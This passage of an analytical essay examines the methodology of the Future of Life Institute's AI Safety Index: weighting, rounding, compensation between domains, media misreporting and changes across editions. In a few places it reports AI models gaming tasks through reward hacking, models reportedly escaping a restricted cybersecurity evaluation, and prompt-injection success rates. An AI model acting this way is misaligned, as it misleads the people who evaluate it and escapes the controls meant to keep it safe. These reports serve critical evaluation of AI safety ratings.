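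Paruolo and colleagues object that effective weights can be negative, which makes them unreliable as shares of influence, though none is negative here. They instead measure how much the variation in overall scores would be expected to fall if one item were held fixed. When the relationship is linear, this equals the squared correlation in the last column. By that measure, Existential Safety looks important, because its few passing grades all went to the three companies that lead overall. Those grades alone could predict much of the overall result. But the other domains already put the same three companies on top, so Existential Safety mostly widens their lead.

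Based on the letter grades, the order of companies stays the same if Existential Safety's weight rises from 17% to 99% of the overall score and the other domains share the rest equally. At very high weights, though, the hidden decimal scores could reorder the companies with Fs. Dropping Existential Safety doesn't change the order either, nor does dropping Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks or Information Sharing. Without Governance and Accountability, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud tie. Dropping Current Harms has the largest effect, moving xAI from seventh to fifth.

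Current Harms has this effect because it agrees less with the other domains, not because its grades vary more. Its correlation with the catastrophic average is 0.69 across all nine companies, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. Becker and colleagues treat negative correlations between items as a sign of a conceptual problem with adding them together, so the Index passes that test overall. But among the lower six companies, the correlation is about −0.09. The two kinds of grade are practically unrelated in that group, so changing the weights can reorder those companies but not the leaders. Six companies are too few to show that this holds more generally.

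### Averages and the lowest-grade rule

Whatever the weights, the overall score is still an average, so a good grade in one domain can offset a bad one in another, which statisticians call compensation. For example, if Anthropic's Existential Safety grade fell 1.3 points, from a D+ to an F, and its governance grade rose 1.3 points, from a B to an A+, its overall score would not change. The OECD points out that weights in an average are rates of exchange between items, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. The Index weights its six domains equally, so a grade point gained in any domain makes up for one lost in any other.

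The OECD gives an example in which one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four items and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, although conditions in the two countries are very different. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, lets high scores make up less for low ones, so the first country gets 2.14 and the second still gets 6. Applied to the Index's letter grades, it gives Anthropic 2.45, OpenAI 2.05 and Google DeepMind 1.87. The other six companies get zero because each has at least one F, which counts as zero. The exact scores behind some of those Fs are probably above zero, so using them would give a less harsh result.

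Another method compares companies two at a time and counts the domains in which each is ahead, regardless of the margin. The OECD recommends this kind of method when weights are meant to express importance. With equal weights, it ranks xAI above Z.ai, because xAI has better grades in both Risk Assessment and Safety Frameworks, Z.ai has a better grade only in Current Harms, and they tie in the other three domains. Z.ai ranks higher under the average because its lead in Current Harms is so large, and the pairwise count does not reflect how badly xAI did there.

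The strictest rule gives each company its lowest domain grade. Anthropic and OpenAI get a D+, Google DeepMind gets a D, and the other six get an F. No company has a grade lower than its Existential Safety grade, so the overall grades match the Existential Safety grades exactly. Existential Safety has the least influence on the average, but under this rule it determines the whole ranking, and Current Harms has no effect. Anthropic's Current Harms grade could fall from a B- to a D+ without changing its overall grade, whereas the same fall would lower its average by 0.23 points.

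The lowest-grade rule also hides improvement. If Meta earned an A in five domains and kept its F in Existential Safety, its letter grades would average 5 × 4.0 / 6 = 3.33, a B+, well above any overall grade in the Index today. Under the lowest-grade rule, Meta would still have an F, the same as Mistral.

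## Should present harms and catastrophic risk share one grade?

One scorecard should probably cover both present harms and catastrophic risk, because evidence about one sometimes bears on the other. Averaging them into a single letter grade is harder to defend. Supporters can argue that the same good habits protect against both, that a company's conduct today shows how it will behave when more is at stake, and that the public notices one letter more easily than six. Each argument is partly right, but none requires an average.

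### The case for one grade

A company that listens to worried employees, lets outsiders test its models and reports incidents quickly is better placed to deal with both a harmful chatbot and a dangerous future system. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) finds similar overlaps between two research communities that often disagree. Ethics researchers' interest in transparency about how models work overlaps with safety researchers' work on interpretability, and their interest in holding someone accountable for a system overlaps with work on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise systems that are hard to check.

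The Index's grades support only half of this argument. Across the nine companies, a company's average grade in the two shared domains, Governance and Accountability and Information Sharing, has a correlation of 0.97 with its grades for catastrophic risk and 0.79 with its grade for Current Harms. Among the lower six companies, the correlations are 0.83 and 0.26. Companies with better governance and disclosure are therefore also better prepared for catastrophe, at least on paper, but their products don't reliably do less harm now. This may be partly because the grades for governance, disclosure and preparation all depend heavily on what companies publish, while the Current Harms grade relies more on outside benchmarks and reported incidents. Nine companies are also too few for a firm conclusion.

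Conduct is better evidence than a policy document. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI reportedly didn't follow its employees' advice to tell the police. A warning about a user planning a biological attack might go through the same people, so this failure is relevant to catastrophic risk. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that whistleblowing records at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud didn't match the companies' policies. For Google DeepMind, they cited complaints of retaliation and employees' dissent over military contracts. SaferAI scores only written commitments, so it would miss all of this.

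A good record on present harms is weaker evidence of how a company would handle catastrophic risk. Companies get constant feedback on present harms from users, journalists and courts, so they can become good at fixing the problems that people notice, but they can't practise on catastrophes in the same way. A chatbot's refusal of abusive requests is also weak evidence that its developer could control a model that hides its abilities. The three companies with the best grades for Current Harms (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) were among the four that weakened their pledges to pause. But companies that never made such a pledge had none to weaken, so the comparison makes the leaders look worse than they are.

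Nobody can check directly whether a company's record on present harms predicts how it would handle an AI catastrophe, because there hasn't been one. The correlation between the Index's grades for the two kinds of harm isn't enough to show this either, because the grade for catastrophic risk measures only preparation, which may turn out to be useless.

A company's bad record on present harms should make readers doubt its plans for catastrophic risk, but a good record can't make up for having no plan. An average adds points for a good record whether or not there is a plan. Reviewers could make better use of the record by lowering a company's grade for preparation when its conduct suggests that it won't keep its promises.

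The argument about publicity is plausible, but two letter grades would also fit in a headline. Some readers already ignore the overall grade. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of the dangers from AI, reproduces only the Existential Safety grades from the Summer 2025 Index and notes that no company scored above a D.

### The case against one grade

Z.ai's overall score shows the problem with letting a good mark offset a bad one. Its model had the best score for refusals on AIR-Bench, but Z.ai publishes the model's weights, so other people can try to train those refusals away. The company has an F for Existential Safety, while its C- for Current Harms supplies about a third of its overall score of 0.88. Without the Current Harms domain, its average would be between 0.66 and 0.72, on the border between a D- and an F.

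It is sometimes reasonable to let a company's strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Strong safeguards against misuse can partly make up for weak testing, for example, because safeguards and testing both reduce the chance of the same disaster. This doesn't work when the harms fall on different people. A girl whose classmates used Grok to make fake nude pictures of her is no better off if xAI improves its tests for biological weapons.

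The grades for the two kinds of harm also rest on different evidence. When the institute averages them, a reader can't tell how much of the result is based on past events and how much on experts' opinions about what might happen.

Finally, any weight depends on a judgment about how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and who would suffer. As an invented example, suppose AI now causes 1,000 deaths a year and a catastrophe would kill 100 million people. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, ten times that of present harms. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected toll is 100, a tenth of that of present harms. Nobody can measure the probability well enough to choose between these figures, and the Index's equal weights aren't based on any estimate of it.

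Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle the weights. A reader might care more about harms that are certain than harms that are unlikely, or count the loss of all future generations as far worse than the deaths themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* criticises rich countries' focus on existential risk for "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It argues that the kind of misinformation Kenya has already experienced could do much more damage in the global South. The Index's grading sheets sort incidents by company, so a Current Harms grade doesn't show where the victims live.

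### Which harm should come first?

People who put extinction first argue that humanity could not learn from a mistake that caused it. In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling for extinction from AI to be a global priority "alongside" dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, and David Krueger, one of the Index's reviewers, initiated it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares two surveys that used the statement's wording. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, compared with about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But people can agree that extinction should be a priority "alongside" other risks without thinking it should outweigh them, so these figures don't support giving it any particular weight.

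Other people think concern about catastrophic risk draws attention away from those whom AI harms now. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Money, talent and attention are limited, and on this view focusing on unlikely disasters leaves less for current victims. AI experts also disagree. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), one expert says the biggest risk is that people rule out catastrophe as impossible, while another sees the most pressing current risk as "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways".

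People concerned with present harms and people concerned with catastrophic risk both have reason to dislike an average. A company could raise its overall grade by improving its chatbot's refusals while it has no plan for controlling more powerful systems, or by publishing better plans while its chatbot keeps hurting people.

#### Do warnings about extinction distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, that tested whether such warnings distract the public. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

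Each treatment group read five news headlines with their opening texts, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were, and how much they would matter.

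The headlines about existential risk did make people take that risk more seriously. On a scale from 1 to 5, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 in the first study and 0.25 in the third. This table shows what the same headlines did to people's views of immediate harms:

| Question about immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
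| Could AI cause them? | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Could AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| How likely are they? | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| How likely are they? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| How much would they matter? | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| How much would they matter? | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The last column is adjusted for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant. Only one of the seven changes is negative, and it just misses that threshold. The larger third study didn't reproduce it, though that study had no British participants. Overall, participants rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones and as about equally serious if they happened.

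This is fairly good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A regulator who hires a biosecurity expert may have no money left for a child-safety expert, even though a reader can worry about both risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open how these narratives affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

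Hoes and Gilardi used factor analysis, which finds answers that vary together, and found that existential and immediate risks formed two separate groups. The public apparently sees them as different, which is a modest reason to grade them separately. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich press release that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and separate grades are compatible with that.

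#### Is there a conflict at all?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from bias and loss of privacy to large-scale terrorism. They want each effort judged on its merits, and researchers on social harms to have a voice in political discussions of AI safety. This is a good argument for covering both kinds of harm in one scorecard, but it doesn't show how to combine them into one grade, because comparing merits still requires a view about which harms matter more.

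Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe. She distinguishes the usual picture, a decisive risk in which a superintelligent system causes a sudden disaster, from an accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until some event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example, set in 2040, is a catastrophe that no single AI system could have caused. Manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and rights violations have already weakened institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust what they read or hear can't agree on how to respond. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

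Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to recover. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how fast a local crisis can spread. That explains why a collapse could be global, but not why it would be permanent, and the world largely recovered from the pandemic. Her scenario is a thought experiment. She doesn't estimate how likely it is, and she calls for simulations to test it.

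If she is right, present harms deserve more weight in judging catastrophic risk, but the Index would still measure the wrong ones. The damage in her scenario comes largely from mass unemployment, loss of trust and surveillance, while the Current Harms domain mostly covers benchmarks, safeguards and individual incidents. The damage also builds up across many companies, so each could get a decent grade while the total damage grew. And if harms make each other worse, adding up points underestimates the danger of having several at once.

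Kasirzadeh recommends centralised control of the most advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share data about how harms combine. That is closer to a set of linked grades than to one average.

### Alternatives to one letter

The best format depends on who is using the rating:

| Format | Buyer | Regulator | Citizen |
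|---|---|---|---|
| One overall letter | Rough comparison of suppliers | Little help in finding a breach | Quick comparison, but unclear which danger it reflects |
| Two separate grades | Separates the product's record from the supplier's preparation | Shows which kind of law may need attention | Shows whether the concern is harm now or later |
| Profile without a total | Lets the buyer pick the relevant domains | Shows which practices are weak | Detailed, but slow to compare |
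| Minimum in every domain | Easy way to rule out suppliers | Closest to a legal standard | Clear pass or fail, but hides progress |
| Weights that readers can change | Ranking that fits the buyer's priorities | Shows how much the order depends on values | Useful mainly to people willing to experiment |

Separate grades for present harms and catastrophic risk would help most readers. Based on the published letter grades, Z.ai would get a C- for present harms and an F, or at best a D-, for catastrophic risk. Meta would get a D- for present harms and a D or D+ for catastrophic risk. A school choosing a chatbot would probably care more about present harms, where Z.ai is ahead. A legislator worried about biological weapons would care more about catastrophic risk, where Meta is probably ahead.

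The second grade still matters to buyers, because they can lose access to a product over dangers unrelated to how they use it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security.

If the institute split the grade in two, it would be better to report governance and disclosure, the two shared domains, separately. Counting them in both grades would make the grades look more alike than the harms are. The institute would also have to move the virology test out of Current Harms.

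The institute could easily publish the domain grades without an overall grade, because the Index already includes all six. This would help regulators more than busy citizens. Journalists would probably calculate an overall grade anyway, and the institute would lose control over how they did it.

**A minimum standard** would stop good refusals from making up for a missing plan, but the institute would have to choose the minimum carefully. If it required any passing grade in every domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would qualify. But on the institute's scale for Risk Assessment, a D means that serious harms are "poorly controlled", and a regulator would probably not want to endorse that standard. If the minimum were a C, no company would qualify.

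A penalty is a milder option. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*, which rates countries, cuts a country's score by 4% for one documented case of its government using AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights or democracy, rising to 10% for four or more. The stated aim is that such failures are "not offset by stronger performance elsewhere", but a 10% cut is too small to guarantee that. If the AI Safety Index applied one to Anthropic, the company's score would fall from 2.66 to 2.39, still above OpenAI's 2.28.

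**Adjustable weights** let readers apply their own values. Readers can already do this by hand with the weights that Stelling and colleagues print beside SaferAI's criteria. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a dashboard that does the arithmetic for AI models. It combines a model's safety score, s, with a measure of its capability, c, because a capable model may do more damage when it misbehaves. The reader chooses the weight on capability, w:

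score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Suppose one model scores 80 for safety and 60 for capability, and another scores 60 for safety and 20 for capability. If w is 0, only safety counts, and the first model leads 80 to 60. If w is 0.5, the second leads 69 to 57.

A similar tool for company ratings could include a slider that shifts weight between present harms and catastrophic risk. The institute would first need to publish its exact domain scores. Readers still couldn't change the weights inside a domain, because each reviewer chooses those privately. Companies could also advertise whichever weights made them look best. In the Summer 2026 Index, that would mostly help the lower six companies, since shifting the weight barely affects the top three.

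## What does a C+ tell a reader, and how are the grades misread?

Anthropic's C+ in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 Index is an average of expert opinions on how the company's documented practices compare with a fixed standard. It does not estimate how likely the company is to cause harm. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns business readers that the scores "are not certifications of how safely individual models perform in production", and recommends using the Index to compare suppliers' governance rather than their products.

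Anthropic's C+ is far above the nine companies' average score of 1.27, which is a D, whereas a C+ at school suggests an average student. Reviewers grade against an absolute standard, so all nine companies could in principle get an A, or all could fail. The letter also can't be compared directly with another rater's scores. SaferAI's highest score was Anthropic's 34%, which would be a failing mark in most schools.

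A letter grade can't be converted into a probability. Stuart Russell, one of the Index's reviewers, told The Independent in *‘Most harmful’ AI revealed in new safety study* that he wants proof that companies can reduce the annual risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million, in line with requirements for nuclear reactors. He said companies instead admit the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. If a company cut its risk from one in three to one in ten, it would have made real progress, but the risk would still be millions of times higher than Russell's target, and the grading rule doesn't specify which letter the company should get.

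An overall grade can also hide large differences between domains. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for Information Sharing with a D+ for Existential Safety. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) handled this well in covering the Winter 2025 edition. It reported that Anthropic had the highest overall score, and that its D for existential safety meant it had no adequate strategy for preventing catastrophic misuse or loss of control.

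### Company grades as a measure of harmful apps

In the Winter 2025 edition, the institute graded companies, and only one of its six domains, Current Harms, was mainly about how their products behave. The Independent's headline about the "most harmful" AI suggests instead that the edition ranked products by the damage they do, and the article's picture caption says that researchers rated apps like ChatGPT and Gemini. The text of the article is mostly about companies' failure to manage catastrophic risks.

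In the Future of Life Institute's Winter 2025 results, different companies came last overall and on Current Harms. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest overall score, 0.98, but it scored 1.43 on Current Harms, where xAI came last with 0.57 despite ranking fourth overall. A reader who saw only the overall scores would probably take Alibaba Cloud for the most harmful company. DeepSeek ranked seventh overall but fourth on Current Harms, with 1.67 compared with OpenAI's 1.77.

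Tests of individual models are a better guide to how an app will behave than a company's grade. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan, an AI safety startup that tests models as agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). One measure is reward hacking, or exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, although both companies have a C in the Summer 2026 Index.

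Google did best on another measure, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides malicious instructions in material that the model processes. Attackers got control of Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan tested newer models than the Index's reviewers did, so its results don't show that the reviewers were wrong, but they do show that a buyer can't use a single grade for Google DeepMind to decide which Google model to trust, or with what.

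### First place and "safe"

Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opens by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". He presents this as contradicting the reported use of its technology in the strike on the girls' school in Minab. He may not believe the description, since he puts "safest" in quotation marks in his title. The experts gave Anthropic a C+ and criticised its military work, and they did not call it safe. It came first because the other eight companies did worse, which is possible even if all nine are unsafe.

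The Index also grades how carefully a company works, without adjusting for how dangerous its models are. The Future of Life Institute writes in its introduction to the Summer 2026 edition that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for as little as $50 a run. A company with an F and much weaker models might pose a smaller risk of catastrophe today than Anthropic does. Good practices matter more as models become more capable, but a high grade does not show that a company's practices are good enough for the models it has built.

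### Missing evidence and bad practice

The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", but much of the evidence file for Mistral consists of empty entries. The Institute's wording encourages readers to treat missing evidence as proof of bad practice.

The two latest editions give some idea of how much not answering the institute's survey can hurt a company's ranking. xAI answered for Winter 2025 and ranked fourth, while Meta did not and ranked sixth. For Summer 2026, Meta answered and rose to fourth, while xAI did not and fell to seventh.

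In its Winter 2025 answers, xAI described who oversees whistleblowing, how independent the investigations are, what its policy covers and how it protects people who report problems. It scored 1.20, a D, for Governance and Accountability. In Summer 2026, without those answers, it received an F (below 0.7), though its whistleblowing policy may not have changed. Over the same period, its Information Sharing score fell from 2.20 to the D range (1.0 to just under 1.3).

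xAI's six domain scores added up to 7.05 in Winter 2025 and must add up to about 3.9 in Summer 2026, because 6 × 0.65 = 3.9. Of this fall of about 3.15 points, Information Sharing accounts for 0.9 to 1.2 and Governance and Accountability for 0.5 to 1.2, depending on the unpublished decimals. Together, the two domains that depend most on what a company tells outsiders therefore explain between 44% and 76% of the fall.

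Some of that probably had other causes. For example, reviewers also criticised xAI's silence on most policy questions, and Meta answered the survey but also published a detailed safety report on its new model. Still, xAI may not have become less careful by as much as its score fell.

An F can reflect documented harm, as xAI's does for Current Harms, or mostly missing evidence, as DeepSeek's does for Risk Assessment. An F for missing evidence is still a good reason for a buyer to question the company, or to choose another supplier if it won't answer.

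### Mistral's objection

When AFP asked Mistral about its last place, the company replied that the framework does not suit its approach to developing AI models, according to the AFP story on NDTV. Mistral develops open models, which users can download and modify. AFP reported no further details of the objection, but it might rest on how little control a developer keeps over an open model. Once people have downloaded the model, the developer can't watch how they use it, filter their requests or withdraw it. Some indicators seem to assume that the developer keeps this control. Nobody can reliably protect the safeguards of a freely modifiable model against fine-tuning, and businesses that run the model themselves write their own system prompts. A developer could reasonably say that whoever runs the model becomes responsible for these things.

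This argument has some merit for a few indicators, but it can't explain most of Mistral's F. If a reviewer weights the nine Current Harms indicators equally, protection against fine-tuning counts for 1/54 of the overall score. If Mistral now gets nothing for it, an A would add 4.0 / 54 = 0.07 and raise the company's score from 0.33 to 0.40, still below DeepSeek's 0.47.

Z.ai's best model is open too, but the company scored 0.88. It answered the survey, and its model did far better than Mistral's on AIR-Bench. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a response. The institute recommends that Mistral publish a safety framework and governance structure, engage seriously with existential safety and improve its benchmark results, all of which Mistral could do while keeping its models open.

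The Winter 2025 Index also gave developers some credit for releasing model weights, which it counted as support for outside safety research. Two reviewers objected that releasing the weights of the most advanced systems might do more harm than good.

Some of the tests also matter more for open models, because copies stay in use after a dangerous flaw is found, whereas a company can change a closed model for everyone. Gray Swan found open-weight models generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones. Its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, told reporters that anyone hosting such a model wants to know that it has "reasonable alignment built in" by default, iAfrica reports. An index that suited Mistral better might replace the fine-tuning indicator with one for whether a developer tests its models with the safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. That would probably be a harder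 test for Mistral than the current one.

### Where one letter ends and the next begins

The institute rounds down when it turns a score into a letter, so Anthropic's 2.66 falls just short of a B- (2.7) and OpenAI's 2.28 just short of a C+ (2.3). It doesn't state this rule, but all 48 exact domain scores and all eight overall scores in its Winter 2025 edition fit it. For example, Google DeepMind's 2.68 for Risk Assessment was a C+, and DeepSeek's 1.67 for Current Harms was a D+.

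If the institute instead rounded each score to the nearest letter, six of the nine companies in the Summer 2026 Index would get a better grade:

| Company | Score | Published letter | Nearest letter | Smallest change that would alter the published letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | up 0.04 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | up 0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | down by more than 0.01 |
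| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | down by more than 0.02 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | up 0.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | up 0.13 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | up 0.05 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | up 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | up 0.37 |

Under the other rounding rule, only Mistral would fail, so the institute could not have reported one failing company each from the United States, China and Europe. Both rules are reasonable, and the institute's has the advantage of never giving a company a grade it didn't fully reach. But the number of Fs depends partly on which one is used.

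A single reviewer can also change a company's overall letter grade. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised OpenAI's grade by a full letter, say from a C to a B, OpenAI's overall score would rise by 1.0 / 7 / 6 = 0.024, about as much as it needed to move from a C to a C+. The Winter 2025 edition required at least three reviewers per domain, and with only three, the same change would add 1.0 / 3 / 6 = 0.056.

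If one reviewer changed one domain grade by a full letter, that could move OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta into a different overall grade. It could also move Anthropic or xAI if only three reviewers graded the domain. The order at the top of the table is more reliable than the letters, because OpenAI would still rank second with a C+ and Google DeepMind would still rank third with a C-.

### Comparing editions

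The institute keeps its indicators fairly stable so readers can follow companies over time, but each edition has added a company and changed some indicators. The December 2024 row in this table relies on *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Edition | Companies | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Changes |
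|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | C | D+ or lower | D+ or lower | First edition |
| Summer 2025 | 7 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | DeepSeek added; 33 or 34 indicators |
| Winter 2025 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | Alibaba Cloud added; 35 indicators; eight reviewers, two of them new |
| Summer 2026 | 9 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | Mistral added; 37 indicators; seven reviewers, one of them new |

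The number of indicators for Summer 2025 is uncertain because the Winter 2025 edition gives the total as 34, but the additions and removals it describes imply 33.

OpenAI's C+ in Winter 2025 was correct. Its domain scores average (3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) / 6 = 2.31, just above the boundary between a C and a C+. Its score fell by only 0.03 when it dropped to a C in Summer 2026, a change that one reviewer could have caused. The institute marks this drop with a downward arrow. Google DeepMind's score fell by more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but has no arrow because both scores earn a C.

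Letter grades can also exaggerate improvement. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B-, but the earlier score was 2.65, so a rise of 0.05 would have been enough to change the letter. In the same edition, reviewers criticised the company for weakening its pledge to pause.

Several findings hold despite the changes in method. Anthropic has come first in all four editions, and no company has ever scored above a C+. In the last three editions, OpenAI came second and Google DeepMind third, both at least half a point ahead of the fourth company, and no company scored above a D+ in Existential Safety. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also kept most of the gains they made between Summer and Winter 2025. Some of those gains may come from the three indicators that the institute added to Information Sharing in Winter 2025, which record whether companies have signed voluntary commitments.

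Changes among the other companies are harder to interpret. DeepSeek scored 0.37, then 1.02, then 0.47. Its score rose in the edition when the institute began giving reviewers summaries of Chinese regulation, and Z.ai, also a Chinese company, rose from 0.62 to 1.12 in the same edition. But the institute kept the summaries in Summer 2026, and both companies' scores fell. By then DeepSeek had a new flagship model, two reviewers had left the panel and a new one had joined.

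In Winter 2025, the scores of the companies in fourth to eighth place were all within 0.19 of each other, so a small change in score could move a company up or down several places. Meta needed to gain only 0.07 on xAI to overtake it. xAI's fall of 0.52 by Summer 2026 is too large to dismiss as a small change, whatever its cause.

Seven of the eight companies graded in both of the latest editions scored lower in the second, by 0.01 to 0.55 points. The scores alone can't show whether companies got worse or the panel got stricter, and there are signs of both. The leading companies weakened their pledges to pause. But Anthropic also lost at least 0.48 points for Risk Assessment, even though reviewers had already made several of the same complaints in Winter 2025, including the lack of human uplift trials and truly independent reviews. The institute could check whether the panel got stricter by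 asking current reviewers to regrade a few old evidence sheets without telling them the original grades.

### Errors between the reviewers and the reader

Some errors begin in the institute's own documents. The Summer 2026 edition gives OpenAI a C+ in the text and a C in the table, and Axios reported the C. The edition also says that it covers "eight companies" but names nine. Its statement that no company exceeds a C- in Existential Safety is true, but it wrongly suggests that some company received a C-.

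Journalists have added other errors. The AFP story that NDTV carried swaps the ranks of Z.ai, which was fifth, and DeepSeek, which was eighth. The same story also places xAI seventh, just ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral, which contradicts the swapped ranks. AFP also reported that all nine companies are failing on existential threats. In everyday English that is a fair summary of the reviewers' comments, but three of the nine had passing grades in that domain.

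Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, OpenAI Lead New AI Safety Index* (2025) made a larger mistake by printing the Summer 2025 grades in its coverage of the Winter 2025 edition, released on 3 December. Its headline listed an F for DeepSeek and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), although both received a D in the new edition. The article also listed a C for OpenAI and a C- for Google DeepMind, so readers missed both companies' recent improvements.

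Sometimes an accurate article has a wrong headline. The *Fortune* story with "existential safety index" in its headline first ran in the newsletter Tech Brew under an accurate one, *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card*.

### How to read a grade

Suppose a bank is choosing between OpenAI and Google DeepMind for a customer-service chatbot and sees that both have a C.

1. **Check the edition and the results table.** The bank should take the grades from the institute's own table, because news stories and even the institute's text can be wrong. In the Summer 2026 edition, both companies do have a C.
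2. **Compare the scores.** A gap below about 0.1 is best treated as a tie, since two reviewers who each changed one grade by a full letter could close it. OpenAI's lead of 0.27 is larger than that.
3. **Find the domains that fit the question.** For a chatbot, the bank should look first at Current Harms, where both companies have a C. OpenAI's lead comes from other domains, such as Safety Frameworks and Governance and Accountability, which say more about the supplier than about the chatbot.
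4. **Read the evidence behind the letter.** The grading sheets show whether a low grade reflects documented harm or an entry marked "Not Mentioned". In Current Harms, the bank would find that Google DeepMind's HELM Safety score leaves out a test on which its model scored zero.
5. **Look for newer and more specific evidence.** By August, eWeek was reporting that OpenAI models had escaped from a restricted cybersecurity evaluation, too late to affect the grade. It advises buyers to ask suppliers for current test results, independent testing where it exists, plans for handling incidents and the reasons for any important change to their safety commitments. The bank should ask for these for the exact model it plans to use.

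## Do companies change because they are graded?

Since the Future of Life Institute began grading AI companies, more of them have answered its questions, and some have published documents it asked for. There is little evidence that the grades caused these changes, and even less that they made any company's AI safer. New laws, earlier promises and a separate campaign on whistleblowing were pushing companies in the same direction, and some companies' practices got worse while the institute was grading them.

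### How a grade is supposed to work

Raters hope that a public ranking will embarrass companies that do worse than their rivals, and that detailed criteria will show them what to fix. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, calls this a "race to the top" on the web page for the Summer 2025 edition of the institute's index. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), also penalized companies that didn't engage with its survey by one grade step in the transparency domain, which lowered their overall scores by about 0.05 points.

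Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME that some improvements were "low-hanging fruit", such as Zhipu (now Z.ai), xAI and Meta adopting existing guidelines on risk assessment. By the Summer 2026 edition, Zhipu's grade in that domain had fallen from D+ to F, xAI's had risen from F to D-, and Meta's was unchanged at D+.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) gave every company a list of changes that could raise its score with "relatively modest effort". This table compares the advice that outsiders can easily check with the evidence in the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

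| Company | Advice in July 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | Part of the policy is public |
| Google DeepMind | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | No public policy, but some details disclosed |
| Meta | Publish a full whistleblowing policy | No public policy, but some details disclosed |
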